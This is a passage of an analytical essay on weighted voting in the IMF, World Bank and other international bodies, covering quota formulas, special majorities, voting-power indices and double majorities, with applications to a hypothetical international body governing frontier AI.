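Y is the member's share of world GDP, with a 60 percent weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent on GDP adjusted for price differences between countries. O is its share of cross-border payments and receipts, which the IMF calls openness. V is its share of variability, meaning how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and R is its share of official reserves. The exponent, or compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members. A member that scores 100 times as high as another on the four measures has a calculated share only 79 times as large.

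Suppose a state has 20 percent of GDP, 10 percent of openness, 12 percent of variability and 4 percent of reserves. These shares would contribute 10, 3, 1.8 and 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 15 percent before compression. The state would not automatically receive that quota, because the formula guides the distribution of quotas without directly determining it (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025, *A Challenging Imperative*), and the members negotiate the rest.

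Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all votes, according to the IMF.

All quotas together come to about SDR 476.4 billion, which yields 4,764,000 votes. These are 94.498 percent of all votes, so the full total is about 5,041,000. The remaining 277,000 are basic votes, or 1,452 for each of the 191 members. Ethiopia's figures in the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* match this result. Its quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, and the other 1,452 of its 4,459 votes are basic votes.

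| | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | SDR 83 billion | SDR 2.5 million |
| Votes from quota | 830,000 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,452 | 1,477 |
| Share of all quotas | 17.4% | 0.0005% |
| Share of all votes | 16.49% | 0.03% |

Basic votes, which are split equally among all 191 members, account for 98 percent of Tuvalu's votes and less than 0.2 percent of the US total. They narrow the gap between the two countries: the US quota is 33,200 times as large as Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. They do little to change who wins, however, because they make up only about 5.5 percent of all votes. Each member originally had 250 basic votes, so the basic votes' share of the total shrank whenever quotas grew. Members agreed in 2008 to fix the percentage instead, which stopped the decline.

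### What 50, 70 and 85 percent decide

An IMF appendix (2016) lists the financial decisions that need a special majority. *IMF Reforms* (2015), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, covers ordinary business and changes to the IMF's governance.

| What a proposal needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes cast | Approving a loan to a member; other daily business |
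| 70% of all votes | Setting charges on loans; setting the interest rate on SDRs; suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas; creating SDRs; selling gold; changing the number of executive directors |
| 85% of all votes and a majority of governors | Expelling a member |
| 85% of all votes and three-fifths of members | Amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty |

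The 70 and 85 percent thresholds are shares of the total voting power, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, as it does at the GEF. An ordinary majority is a majority of the votes cast.

Any member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 percent. The United States has 16.49 percent and is the only member with a veto over these decisions. Its vote share therefore understates its voting power here, meaning how often its vote can change the result. But to pass such a decision, it still needs the support of members with another 68.5 percent of the votes.

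Other members can block as a group. The Congressional Research Service gives Germany, France and Britain as an example, but the three fell slightly short of a blocking share. By the vote shares in *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* (Weisbrot and Johnston, 2016), they held 14.38 percent before the last reform and 13.57 percent afterwards. With Italy they had 16.63 percent, which was enough.

Poorer members' power to block a decision depends on the threshold. In April 2016, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 63 percent of the votes, so together they could approve or refuse any loan. The remaining members, with 37 percent, could not stop a loan, but together they could block any decision that needed 70 or 85 percent.

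### When the IMF also counts members

Amending the IMF's Articles requires a double majority, one of members and one of voting power. Three-fifths of the 191 members, or 115, must agree, so any 77 members can block an amendment, however few votes they have. The basic votes of 77 members make up only 2.2 percent of the total. Expelling a member requires the agreement of governors representing at least 96 countries.

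An amendment at the IMF needs approval from 60 percent of member states, the same share the GEF requires. It also needs 85 percent of the voting power, whereas the GEF's second threshold is 60 percent, so the United States can block an amendment alone. A single state can therefore hold a veto under a double majority if one of the thresholds is high enough.

The Articles make an even stricter exception for a few guarantees. For example, every member would have to agree to remove the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent.

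### One director, one block of votes

Each country has its own governor on the Board of Governors, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors normally meet once a year and have delegated nearly all their powers to the Executive Board, which usually meets several times a week. The Executive Board had 24 directors until 2024, when members added a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* (2023) reports that the United States proposed that seat the year before it was added.

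The largest members each have their own director. Most others form groups that elect one director between them, and under the Articles that director must cast all the group's votes as a block. Suppose a group of eight countries holds 3 percent of the votes, and its largest member holds 1.6 percent. If the director supports a proposal that the seven smaller members oppose, all 3 percent still count in favour. At the GEF, by contrast, a Council member can split the group's votes when its states disagree.

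Block voting can therefore add a country's votes to the side it opposes. If a frontier AI body copied this rule and placed several non-holders in a group led by a holder, the non-holders' votes could help approve a training run they all wanted to stop. IMF members can switch groups, and some have done so to gain a larger say, but switching does not help with a vote already under way.

### The World Bank's version

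The Articles of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank's main lending arm, give each member one vote per share plus an equal portion of a pool of basic votes, which makes up 5.55 percent of the total. Amending the Articles takes three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes, as at the IMF. The United States has a little over 15 percent of the votes, which gives it an effective veto at both institutions (The National, 2026).

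Until 1989, an amendment needed only 80 percent of the votes. Members raised the threshold when the US share was falling below 20 percent, so the United States kept its veto even as other countries gained a larger share of the votes.

Countries gain votes at the World Bank mostly by buying more shares. In 2018, shareholders approved a $13 billion capital increase that also raised the voting power of China and other large emerging economies, according to Space War's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018). The United States backed the increase as part of a package that made loans more expensive for countries like China. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said middle-income countries disliked the higher charges but accepted them because more money would be available overall.

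World Bank members had until 16 April 2026 to pay for the 2018 shares. Two days earlier, the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on international finance, called in its *Communiqué* (2026) for progress on what to do with shares that nobody had taken up. Its ministers also want the Bank to prepare for its next shareholding review, in 2030.

### Equal totals at MIGA

The Bank's insurance arm, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), protects companies that invest abroad against risks such as war and expropriation. Its 1985 founding convention used weighted votes but was meant to give developed and developing countries the same total. Each member received one vote per share plus a fixed number of membership votes, which helped the group with more countries.

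Suppose developed countries number n₁ and hold S₁ shares, while developing countries number n₂ and hold S₂ shares. If each country also has b membership votes, the totals are equal when:

n₁b + S₁ = n₂b + S₂, so b = (S₁ − S₂) / (n₂ − n₁)

The convention's original list had 21 developed countries with 59,473 shares and 128 developing countries with 40,527. The formula divides the difference in shares, 18,946, by the difference in the number of countries, 107. The result is about 177, the number the convention adopted. If every listed country had joined, the developed countries would have had 63,190 votes and the developing countries 63,183.

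In the invented AI body with four holders and 40 non-holders, the same method would give each state about 0.56 extra votes for every 1 percent of the budget that a non-holder pays. Each group would then have about 62 votes. The balance would shift whenever states joined or changed their payments, so the body would have to recalculate the extra votes.

Giving two groups equal total votes protects each group less than requiring a majority in both. If all the developing countries on MIGA's list voted together, they would need only one developed country to win an ordinary vote. For major decisions, MIGA's convention requires two-thirds of all votes, from members that also hold at least 55 percent of the shares. Neither group could meet both conditions alone, but a proposal could still pass even if most countries in one group opposed it.

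### How the weights fall behind

Vote shares at the IMF add up to 100 percent, so one member's share can rise only if another's falls. Governments rarely have to accept a smaller quota. Usually every quota rises, and a member loses share because other quotas rise faster than its own. A member's quota cannot change without its consent, but this does not protect its share, since refusing an increase makes the share fall further.

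A large member can instead protect its share by blocking the change. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power." If the US quota stayed the same, an increase of about SDR 47 billion in other members' quotas, roughly a tenth of the present total, would lower the US vote share to 15 percent and end its veto over decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. But the quota increase is itself one of those decisions, so the United States can block it.

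The 2010 reform shows how long even an agreed change can take. That December, the governors approved a package that doubled total quotas and shifted more than 6 percent of quota shares to large emerging economies and underrepresented members. It also required every executive director to be elected, whereas the five largest members had previously appointed theirs. Its key parts could take effect only once 113 of the 188 members at the time, holding 85 percent of the votes, had accepted them. Most members accepted, but under US law the administration could not consent without Congress, which gave its approval only in December 2015. The reform took effect in January 2016.

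The reform took five years even though the United States gave up little. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did not increase total US financial commitments, because money would move from a backup lending fund into the US quota. The United States also kept its veto, as the Treasury pointed out when it sought congressional support. China's vote share rose from 3.81 to 6.16 percent. Weisbrot and Johnston calculate that non-OECD members other than Brazil, Russia, India and China lost a combined three percentage points.

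Strictly applying the present formula would go much further. Colodenco and colleagues find that it would cut the US vote share to 13.99 percent and raise China's from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. No single country would then have a veto, so the United States is very unlikely to agree. Many developing countries have little reason to push for it either. The poorest would lose quota shares, with countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America especially at risk, and GlobalCapital lists Brazil and Russia among the probable losers.

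Increasing basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. Colodenco and colleagues therefore propose changing the formula to give GDP a weight of 85 percent, put more emphasis on price-adjusted GDP, and use stronger compression. They would combine these changes with safeguards for the poorest members. They accept that politically, the United States and Europe must keep their vetoes and China must not gain one.

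### The quota review in 2026

In December 2023 the IMF's governors concluded the sixteenth general review of quotas by approving a 50 percent increase for every member. Because all quotas rise by the same proportion, the increase leaves vote shares almost unchanged. It would raise total quotas to about SDR 715.7 billion and reduce the IMF's reliance on temporary borrowing from its members.

The United States had not ratified this increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. In May the IMF's Executive Board extended the deadline for members to consent by six months, to 15 November (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The Board can extend the deadline again. It is unclear whether the increase had enough support when the November deadline passed.

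The harder question of how to divide the shares was left to the seventeenth review. Members had promised to develop options for changing the shares by June 2025, but the Bretton Woods Project (2025) reports that they postponed this to spring 2026 and settled for a set of principles. The resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026) contain no new formula or target shares. They call for shares that better reflect the world economy, protection for the poorest members and no excessive change to any member's share in a single review. The last condition probably rules out an increase as large as the present formula would give China.

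Governments also disagree about the purpose of a review. In April 2026 the G-24 called for timely progress and said the main goal must be a greater voice for all emerging and developing economies. In September the finance chiefs of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, also demanded a stronger voice at the IMF and the World Bank, according to Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

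The US Treasury said in April that it would seek congressional approval for the sixteenth review. It wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and any change in shares to follow a new formula. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the IMF already had enough resources. These positions give the United States a reason to resist a further quota increase, and the shares are hard to change without one.

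IMF members were still looking for a new quota formula in 2026. One option could raise Ethiopia's quota share, while the G-24 wanted protection for small members (The Rio Times, *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform*, 2026).

### Should those who supply the resources have more votes?

Supporters of weighted voting argue that states will not commit large resources to a body where others decide how to use them. A majority of borrowers could vote for easier loans, and the lenders would then withhold their money, as developed countries did with the UN Capital Development Fund. The US Congress's behaviour supports this argument, since it took five years to approve a reform that preserved the US veto and would surely have been even less willing to approve one that removed it.

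The argument for giving contributors more votes is much stronger than the argument for giving one of them a veto. The GEF's count of contributions protects donors as a group, but no single donor can block a decision. The US veto at the IMF has also delayed the resources that weighting is meant to secure, since other members were ready to enlarge their quotas years before Congress approved the 2010 reform.

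Critics point out that the weights no longer match the economic positions that are supposed to justify them. China produces over 18 percent of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries, and Japan produces 3.5 percent, yet Japan has slightly more votes. According to Colodenco and colleagues, emerging and developing economies account for 60 percent of world output but hold 40 percent of the votes. Their share of output would be smaller at market exchange rates, so the size of this gap depends partly on the measure.

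Underrepresented countries can also create alternative institutions. China and its partners founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined at its launch, although the United States did not join. States that acquired frontier AI later could also create their own institution if they could not gain votes.

More votes might not give borrowers better policies. Weisbrot and Johnston cite a review of IMF agreements with 41 countries during the 2009 recession, which found that 31 included fiscal or monetary policies likely to deepen the downturn. They link these policies to developing countries' lack of influence at the IMF, but argue that these countries rarely use the votes they already have. The review cannot show what the IMF would have done under different voting weights.

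Colodenco and colleagues suggest separating votes on governance from access to loans and SDRs, so that one number no longer determines all three. This could make it easier to give poor countries more access to money without changing who controls the institution, or to change their votes without changing how much they can borrow. A frontier AI body could do the same from the start, with separate rules for what states pay, which models they can use and how many votes they have.

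## How is control under a voting rule measured?

A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often it can change a decision. Suppose a body has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes. A can pass a proposal with either B or C, but not alone. B and C together have only 50 votes, so they always need A. C therefore has as much power as B, even though B has 49 times as many votes.

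Measuring power starts with a list of every coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote in favour. Three members can form eight coalitions, including the empty one. Three of the eight win: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A is critical in all three. B and C are each critical only as A's sole partner, because A needs just one of them to win.

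Governments have overlooked the difference between votes and power. From 1958 to 1972 the Council of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Leech and Leech point out in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* that Luxembourg had a quarter as many votes as West Germany but no power in these decisions.

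Giving small members extra votes can reduce their power. O'Neill and Peleg imagine five members with 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, where 51 are enough to win. The smallest member can win with the largest. If the body then turns 25 of the 100 votes into basic votes, shared equally, the members have 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest and largest now have only 49 votes between them, while the middle three can win on their own. The smallest member has lost all its power despite gaining two votes, because its vote can no longer change any result. O'Neill and Peleg accept that such extreme cases are unlikely in large bodies, but milder ones do occur. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, recounts a 1980 study of a proposed change at the IMF that would have reduced 38 countries' share of the votes but increased their power.

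### The Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman measures

The Banzhaf index divides power according to how often each member is critical. If ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which member i is critical, its index is:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σηⱼ

In the example, A is critical three times and B and C are critical once each, for a total of five. So A's index is 3/5, and B and C each have an index of 1/5.

The Shapley–Shubik index looks at the order in which members join a coalition. In each order, one member is pivotal, because its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The index is the share of all possible orders in which member i is pivotal:

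φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members. The sum covers every losing coalition that member i would turn into a winning one, and s is the size of that coalition before i joins. Three members can join in six orders. A is pivotal in four of them, B only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B.

Both indices show how members share power, but not how much power there is to share. If a proposal needs every member's consent, all members have the same index. They also have the same index if any one of them can pass a proposal alone, although the first body will hardly ever act and the second will act all the time. The sociologist James Coleman therefore proposed three separate measures in 1971. Let ω be the number of winning coalitions among the 2ⁿ possible ones:

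- Power of the body to act = ω / 2ⁿ
- Power of member i to prevent action = ηᵢ / ω
- Power of member i to initiate action = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω)

A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined.

| Measure | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
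|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The body's power to act is 3/8, because three of the eight possible coalitions win. A has a veto, so its power to prevent action is 1. But its power to initiate action is only 3/5, because it can make just three of the five losing coalitions win by joining them.

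The economist Dennis Leech calculated both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices for the IMF's two governing bodies in *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund* (1998), but he prefers the Banzhaf index in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002). Following Coleman, he argues that the Shapley–Shubik index treats a decision as a prize for the winners to divide, whereas most public decisions affect members in the same way however they voted. A decision to permit a large training run would affect members in this way, so the Banzhaf and Coleman measures suit it better than the Shapley–Shubik index, which is more natural for a vote on how to divide a budget.

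### How often the Multilateral Fund's committee could act

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee has seven members from each of two groups, and a contested proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. If all 14 members vote, they can form 2¹⁴, or 16,384, coalitions. Of the 1,001 coalitions with ten members, 931 win and 70 fail because they contain only three members of one group. All 470 larger coalitions win. The committee's power to act is the share of all coalitions that win, which is 1,401 of 16,384, or about 8.6 percent.

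The same count for simpler rules shows which part of the requirement matters most.

| Rule for the 14 members | Winning coalitions | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Eight votes | 6,476 | 39.5% |
| Four votes from each group | 4,096 | 25.0% |
| Ten votes | 1,471 | 9.0% |
| Ten votes, including four from each group | 1,401 | 8.6% |

The two-thirds threshold and the equal number of seats largely determine which coalitions win, since dropping the requirement for separate majorities would add only 70 winning coalitions.

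Each member is critical in 685 of the 1,401 winning coalitions, so its power to prevent action is 49 percent. Its power to initiate action is only 4.6 percent. The Banzhaf index, which is 1/14 for every member, does not show this difference.

### What 17 percent of the votes is worth at the IMF

Leech applied these measures to the IMF's Board of Governors as it stood in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes. The Board's 178 members could form 2¹⁷⁸ coalitions, far too many to list, so Leech used an algorithm that handles the eight largest members separately from the rest.

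| Votes needed | Board's power to act | US power to prevent action | US power to initiate action | US Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 25.4% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 15.9% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 3.6% |

Under a simple majority, the United States had much more power than its share of the votes, and the other members had slightly less. Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes, had 5.55 percent of the power. This is because independent votes tend to cancel out. The other members held 82.45 percent of the votes, so on average those in favour would have about 41 percent. The United States decides the result whenever the other members' votes in favour total more than 32.45 percent but no more than 50 percent. This happens 76 percent of the time because those members' votes are spread over so many countries.

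The 85 percent threshold almost eliminates these differences. It guarantees the United States a veto, but it also lets many small groups block what the United States wants, so the US share of power is almost the same as Japan's. Leech's figures support a warning that John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the wartime negotiations, gave the Americans in 1943. He wrote that their plan for an 80 percent majority would limit their power to obtain changes as much as it increased their power to stop them.

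Leech recommends that the IMF make every decision by simple majority, and argues that the United States should welcome this because it would gain influence. That is doubtful, because the United States would exchange a guaranteed veto for a 76 percent power both to prevent and to initiate action, which is better only for a state that wants many changes. A state that mostly likes the present arrangement, or fears one particular decision, may reasonably prefer the veto. States that hold frontier AI could also prefer a veto if they mainly wanted to avoid restrictions on their companies.

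Leech also calculates the share of votes each member would need for its power to match its 1999 vote share. The United States would need 14.06 percent of the votes to have 17.55 percent of the power under a simple majority, and 69.78 percent of the votes to have the same power under the 85 percent rule.

Petróczy keeps the present voting weights of all 191 members and looks for a better threshold, comparing Banzhaf indices with vote shares at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes. Its share of power is 23.26 percent at a threshold of 50 percent and 2.91 percent at 85 percent. The total gap between votes and power across all members is smallest at 58 percent, where the United States has 16.94 percent of the power. The largest gap for any single member, relative to its votes, is smallest at 60 percent. At that threshold, Djibouti has the largest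 gap, with about 15 percent more power than its share of the votes.

The thresholds that bring voting power closer to voting weight also reduce the share of coalitions that can win, from about half to 26 percent at the 58 percent threshold and 20 percent at the 60 percent threshold. These thresholds depend on the IMF's voting weights, so another body would have to calculate its own.

Voting power can also be unequal within the groups that elect the IMF's executive directors. A director must cast a group's votes as a block, so Leech and Leech examined what would happen if each group decided its position by a weighted vote among its members. They found that 41 countries could never affect the result. In most cases this was because one country had more than half the group's votes, but Estonia was powerless in the Nordic and Baltic group even though no country had a majority there.

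One response is to make the weights less unequal. Leech and Leech (2009), in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance*, find that increasing basic votes has little effect. Even if a quarter of all votes were basic, the United States would still have a larger share of the power than of the votes. They favour a rule that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. In a country with N voters, one person's chance of deciding a close national vote is proportional to 1/√N. To give people in every country equal influence over an international decision, each country's power should therefore be proportional to √N. A country with 100 times the population of another would have ten times the power. Votes based on the square roots of quotas would also bring power much closer to vote shares, although Leech and Leech admit that they have no democratic argument for using quotas.

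### What a second count would change

A double majority keeps the weighted vote and also requires a majority of states. O'Neill and Peleg report a theorem of Peleg's that this rule always distributes power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, at least as equally as weighted votes alone. It is also at least as favourable to large states as one vote per state.

In a variant of the three-member example, A has 60 votes, B has 30 and C has 10. If only votes count, A decides everything and the other two have no power. If a proposal also needs two of the three members, A needs the support of B or C, and the Banzhaf indices become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A's power to prevent action stays at 1, but its power to initiate action falls from 1 to 3/5. The body's power to act falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

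Supporters of a double majority tend to stress the power that large members keep. *Bridging the democratic deficit* (Chowla, Oatham and Wren, 2007) proposes that every IMF decision require the same percentage of members as of votes. It argues that rich countries would find this less threatening than losing quota shares, because they would keep their power to block decisions and lose only a little influence. The rule would indeed preserve their blocking power. But a second count can only remove winning coalitions, so it would reduce both the rich countries' power to initiate action and the IMF's power to act, by an amount that depends on the threshold.

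Chowla and colleagues show who could block particular decisions, but do not calculate indices for their proposal. Raising the interest that the IMF pays its creditors takes 70 percent of the votes. In 2007, countries outside the OECD could stop an increase only if their 48 largest members voted together against it, including Saudi Arabia and China, which had large reserves and stood to gain from the increase. If the increase also needed 70 percent of members, any 60 countries could stop it, though by strict arithmetic 56 of the 184 members would be enough.

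Requiring the same share of members as of votes makes less sense at 85 percent. With 191 members, any 29 could then block a change in quotas, and the 29 smallest hold only about 1 percent of the votes. Chowla and colleagues point out that a quota resolution in 2006 won over 90 percent of the votes and over 87 percent of the members, so it would have passed their test, but by only about two percentage points on the count of members. They also cite a scholar's view that the GEF's double majority has not hampered its work, but they report that the GEF Council had never held a vote under that rule. The GEF's experience is therefore weak evidence of how the rule performs when members disagree.

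The result also depends on what the second count includes. On the IMF's Executive Board, that count could give each director one vote, or one vote for each country the director represents. In 2007, one African director represented 24 countries and had 1.39 percent of the weighted votes. The same director would have had 4.2 percent of a count of directors, but 13.2 percent of a count of countries. Counting directors would have changed little, because OECD members could hold up to 13 of the 24 seats. The Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) made the same objection when Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the incoming head of the IMF, accepted the idea of a double majority. Mohseni-Cheraghlou, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, raises another option, counting the population of the supporting countries.

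Strand and Rapkin (2005), in *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure*, simulated the effect of a double majority on the IMF's Executive Board and found that it would increase developing countries' power. Rapkin and Strand (2006), in *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System*, prefer a second count to more basic votes because a single weight has to combine a state's economic importance with its equality as a state, and nobody can say what the right mixture is. With two counts, the IMF could abolish basic votes and base the weights on GDP alone. They also consider requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries, but think this would force the IMF to create two classes of member and might further complicate the dispute over quotas.

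A second count, of member countries, also gives poor countries influence without their having to buy it. Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate in *The Global Democratic Deficit* that, relative to GDP, a vote at the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs richer ones. Some regional development banks already use a second count to choose their presidents. According to the Center for Global Development, a US think tank, Japan and the United States have a majority of the weighted votes at the Asian Development Bank, but developing countries can block any candidate in the count of members.

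As Rapkin and Strand note, introducing a double majority at the IMF would require amending its Articles, so none of these proposals avoids the US veto.

### Equally likely coalitions

The Banzhaf and Coleman measures treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each state tossed a coin to decide its vote. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order in which states could join a coalition as equally likely. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, whose criticism Leech discusses, argue that we can learn nothing about real decisions from power indices because the indices leave out what states want.

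These numbers predict outcomes very poorly, because states negotiate before they vote and often want the same thing. If 200 parties to the Montreal Protocol voted by tossing coins, they would reach a two-thirds majority less than once in a million votes, yet the parties have repeatedly tightened the treaty's limits. By Leech's figures, only about one in 80,000 coalitions at the IMF reaches 85 percent of the votes, yet the governors approved a quota increase in 2023.

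Leech replies that the indices are for designing institutions and do not claim to model behaviour. Leech and Leech say the indices measure "constitutional power", the power that comes from the rules alone. This defence is good when a body will handle many kinds of business, because alliances change and its founders cannot know who will side with whom. It is much weaker when the founders already know the main division, as they would in a body that joins states that hold a technology and states that do not.

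The Montreal Protocol shows how much the indices can miss when parties vote as blocks. With 150 Article 5 parties and 50 others, requiring a majority of each group as well as two-thirds of all parties removes well under 1 percent of the winning coalitions, so the extra requirement barely changes Coleman's measure. Without it, however, the Article 5 parties could pass proposals alone by voting as a block. In the Multilateral Fund's committee, block voting leaves only four possible combinations of votes, one of which passes a proposal. The committee's power to act is then 25 percent, compared with 8.6 percent when members vote independently, and each group has a veto.

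Researchers can also include states' likely alliances in the index, but the results then depend on how they estimate those alliances. Petróczy describes a 2008 study in which Aleskerov, Kalyagin and Pogorelskiy did this for the IMF, using regional proximity and political and economic ties. They found that the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States under high thresholds such as 85 percent.

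## Do the rules matter when most decisions are taken by consensus?

Power indices assume that members vote. The Multilateral Fund's committee and the GEF Council rarely or never vote, and the boards of the IMF and the World Bank usually reach agreement without a vote, so thresholds and weights might seem unimportant.

### The case that formal votes matter little

Weisbrot and Johnston argue that the US Treasury is the main decision-maker on IMF loans to countries outside Europe, even though the United States has about a sixth of the votes and a loan needs more than half. European governments rarely disagree with the Treasury about these loans, and poorer members generally go along. In 2000 Germany nominated its deputy finance minister, Caio Koch-Weser, to head the IMF. Filling the post requires only a majority of the votes cast, but the nomination failed when the United States opposed it.

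Some argue that new vote shares will make little difference until poorer members organise. They point to the WTO, where developing countries formed blocs, challenged rich countries over issues such as drug patents, and won several times.

Both examples are weaker than they look. Koch-Weser may never have had majority support. Van Houtven writes in a 2002 study for the IMF that Germany had not made sure the wider membership would accept its candidate. Many members also questioned Europe's claim to the post, and there were rival candidates from the United States and Japan. The WTO differs from the IMF in its rules as well as its politics. Any WTO member can stop a decision by objecting, whereas all the countries outside the OECD together cannot stop an IMF loan. Those countries may organise at the WTO because they have more to gain from doing so there.

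### Bargaining in the expectation of a vote

Payton argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote". If a vote will follow failed talks, the side that expects to win has little reason to concede much, and the side that expects to lose may settle for a small improvement. A vote is always possible at the IMF's Board of Governors, because any governor can insist on a formal one under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*.

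The IMF's Executive Board defines agreement in terms of votes, although its chair normally identifies the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. In 1947 the board defined this as a position whose supporters would have enough votes to win, according to Chelsky's *Summarizing the Views of the IMF Executive Board*. Clegg notes that the Secretary asks directors for their positions beforehand and keeps a tally during the meeting. Guidance from 2007 is stricter. It says the required majority should be very comfortable and almost all other directors should be willing not to vote against the proposal.

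A consensus at the IMF can therefore represent most of the votes but not most of the countries. The G-24 (2023) makes the same point about the World Bank's board. It adds that members of both boards say decision-making has become less collegial, which makes voting power more important.

If expected votes matter, poorer members should do better on decisions they have enough votes to block. Two cases in the IMF study fit this prediction. In 1994 the rich countries proposed creating SDRs only for new members that had never received any. Developing countries, led by India's finance minister, Manmohan Singh, blocked the plan. In 2000 they defeated a proposal from the Group of Seven rich countries on what the IMF charges borrowers, and drafted a replacement that the whole board accepted. Creating SDRs takes 85 percent of the votes and setting charges takes 70 percent, so the objectors could block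 both proposals with well under half the votes.

The board also tends to treat related issues as a package in which nothing is final until everything is agreed, so members that can block one item can bargain over the others. Two cases are a small sample, but they are hard to explain if formal votes do not matter.

Larger studies of the board's records show whose views count but not why. *Formal governance matters* (Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis, 2025) analysed 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. When the United States, Germany, Japan, France and Britain expressed a preference for freer markets in a country, its later loans tended to carry more conditions promoting them. Breen's *Whose Voice Counts?* examined 34,162 statements from the IMF's regular reviews of its members' economies. Directors objected more often when a country's policies departed from those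 of the Group of Seven, and their objections concentrated on large economies. Both findings are consistent with bargaining over expected votes, but the states with the most votes also have the most aid and trade to bargain with, so the influence of votes is hard to separate from that of aid and trade.

### Procedures that nobody used

In 1964 developing countries secured a trade forum, the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), with one vote per state. Rich countries expected to be in the minority, and the founding resolution gave minorities a way to delay a vote. Under the rules in UNCTAD's *Basic Documents* (1995), any ten members, or five in its permanent Board, could demand conciliation on a proposal that would substantially affect particular countries' economic interests. This postponed the vote while a small committee, which took no votes itself, looked for an agreement. If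 the committee failed, it reported to the next session.

According to Forethought, states never used this procedure and instead reached agreement informally between blocs. This could mean that the procedure was irrelevant, or that the majority compromised early because it knew that ten states could delay any vote.

How hard states fight over a voting rule is better evidence of whether the rule matters. The UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in 1973, divided the few states that could mine the deep seabed from the many that could not. Payton recounts that the developing countries, which made up well over two-thirds of the participants, wanted majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Economic Community wanted consensus, and they largely got it because they refused to negotiate under majority rule. The conference could vote on a matter of substance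 only after a two-thirds majority had decided that all efforts to reach agreement were exhausted. That majority had to include most of the states taking part in the session (United Nations (2014)).

Oil producers had a similar dispute over the UN climate treaty. Sentient Media reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected in 1991 to a clause allowing a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The annual climate conferences have operated without that clause since. These governments clearly thought that even a rarely used vote would change what they had to concede.

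Payton's wider data give only weak support. Of 102 organisations that can decide without unanimity, 18 also instruct members in their charters to seek consensus. Major powers helped found 78 percent of those 18, compared with 59 percent of the others, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

The seabed negotiations also show that expected votes matter less when the losers could walk away than when they would have to comply. Developing countries could have won every vote, but they would have gained little from a treaty that the mining states ignored.

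### What happens if nothing passes

Under a double majority, opponents can block a proposal by denying it either majority, so the rule favours whichever side prefers the default outcome. This is also true when members seek consensus, because that side can wait.

Suppose the invented body of four holders and 40 non-holders uses a two-group majority. A proposal needs votes from at least three holders and 21 non-holders, so any two holders or any 20 non-holders can defeat it.

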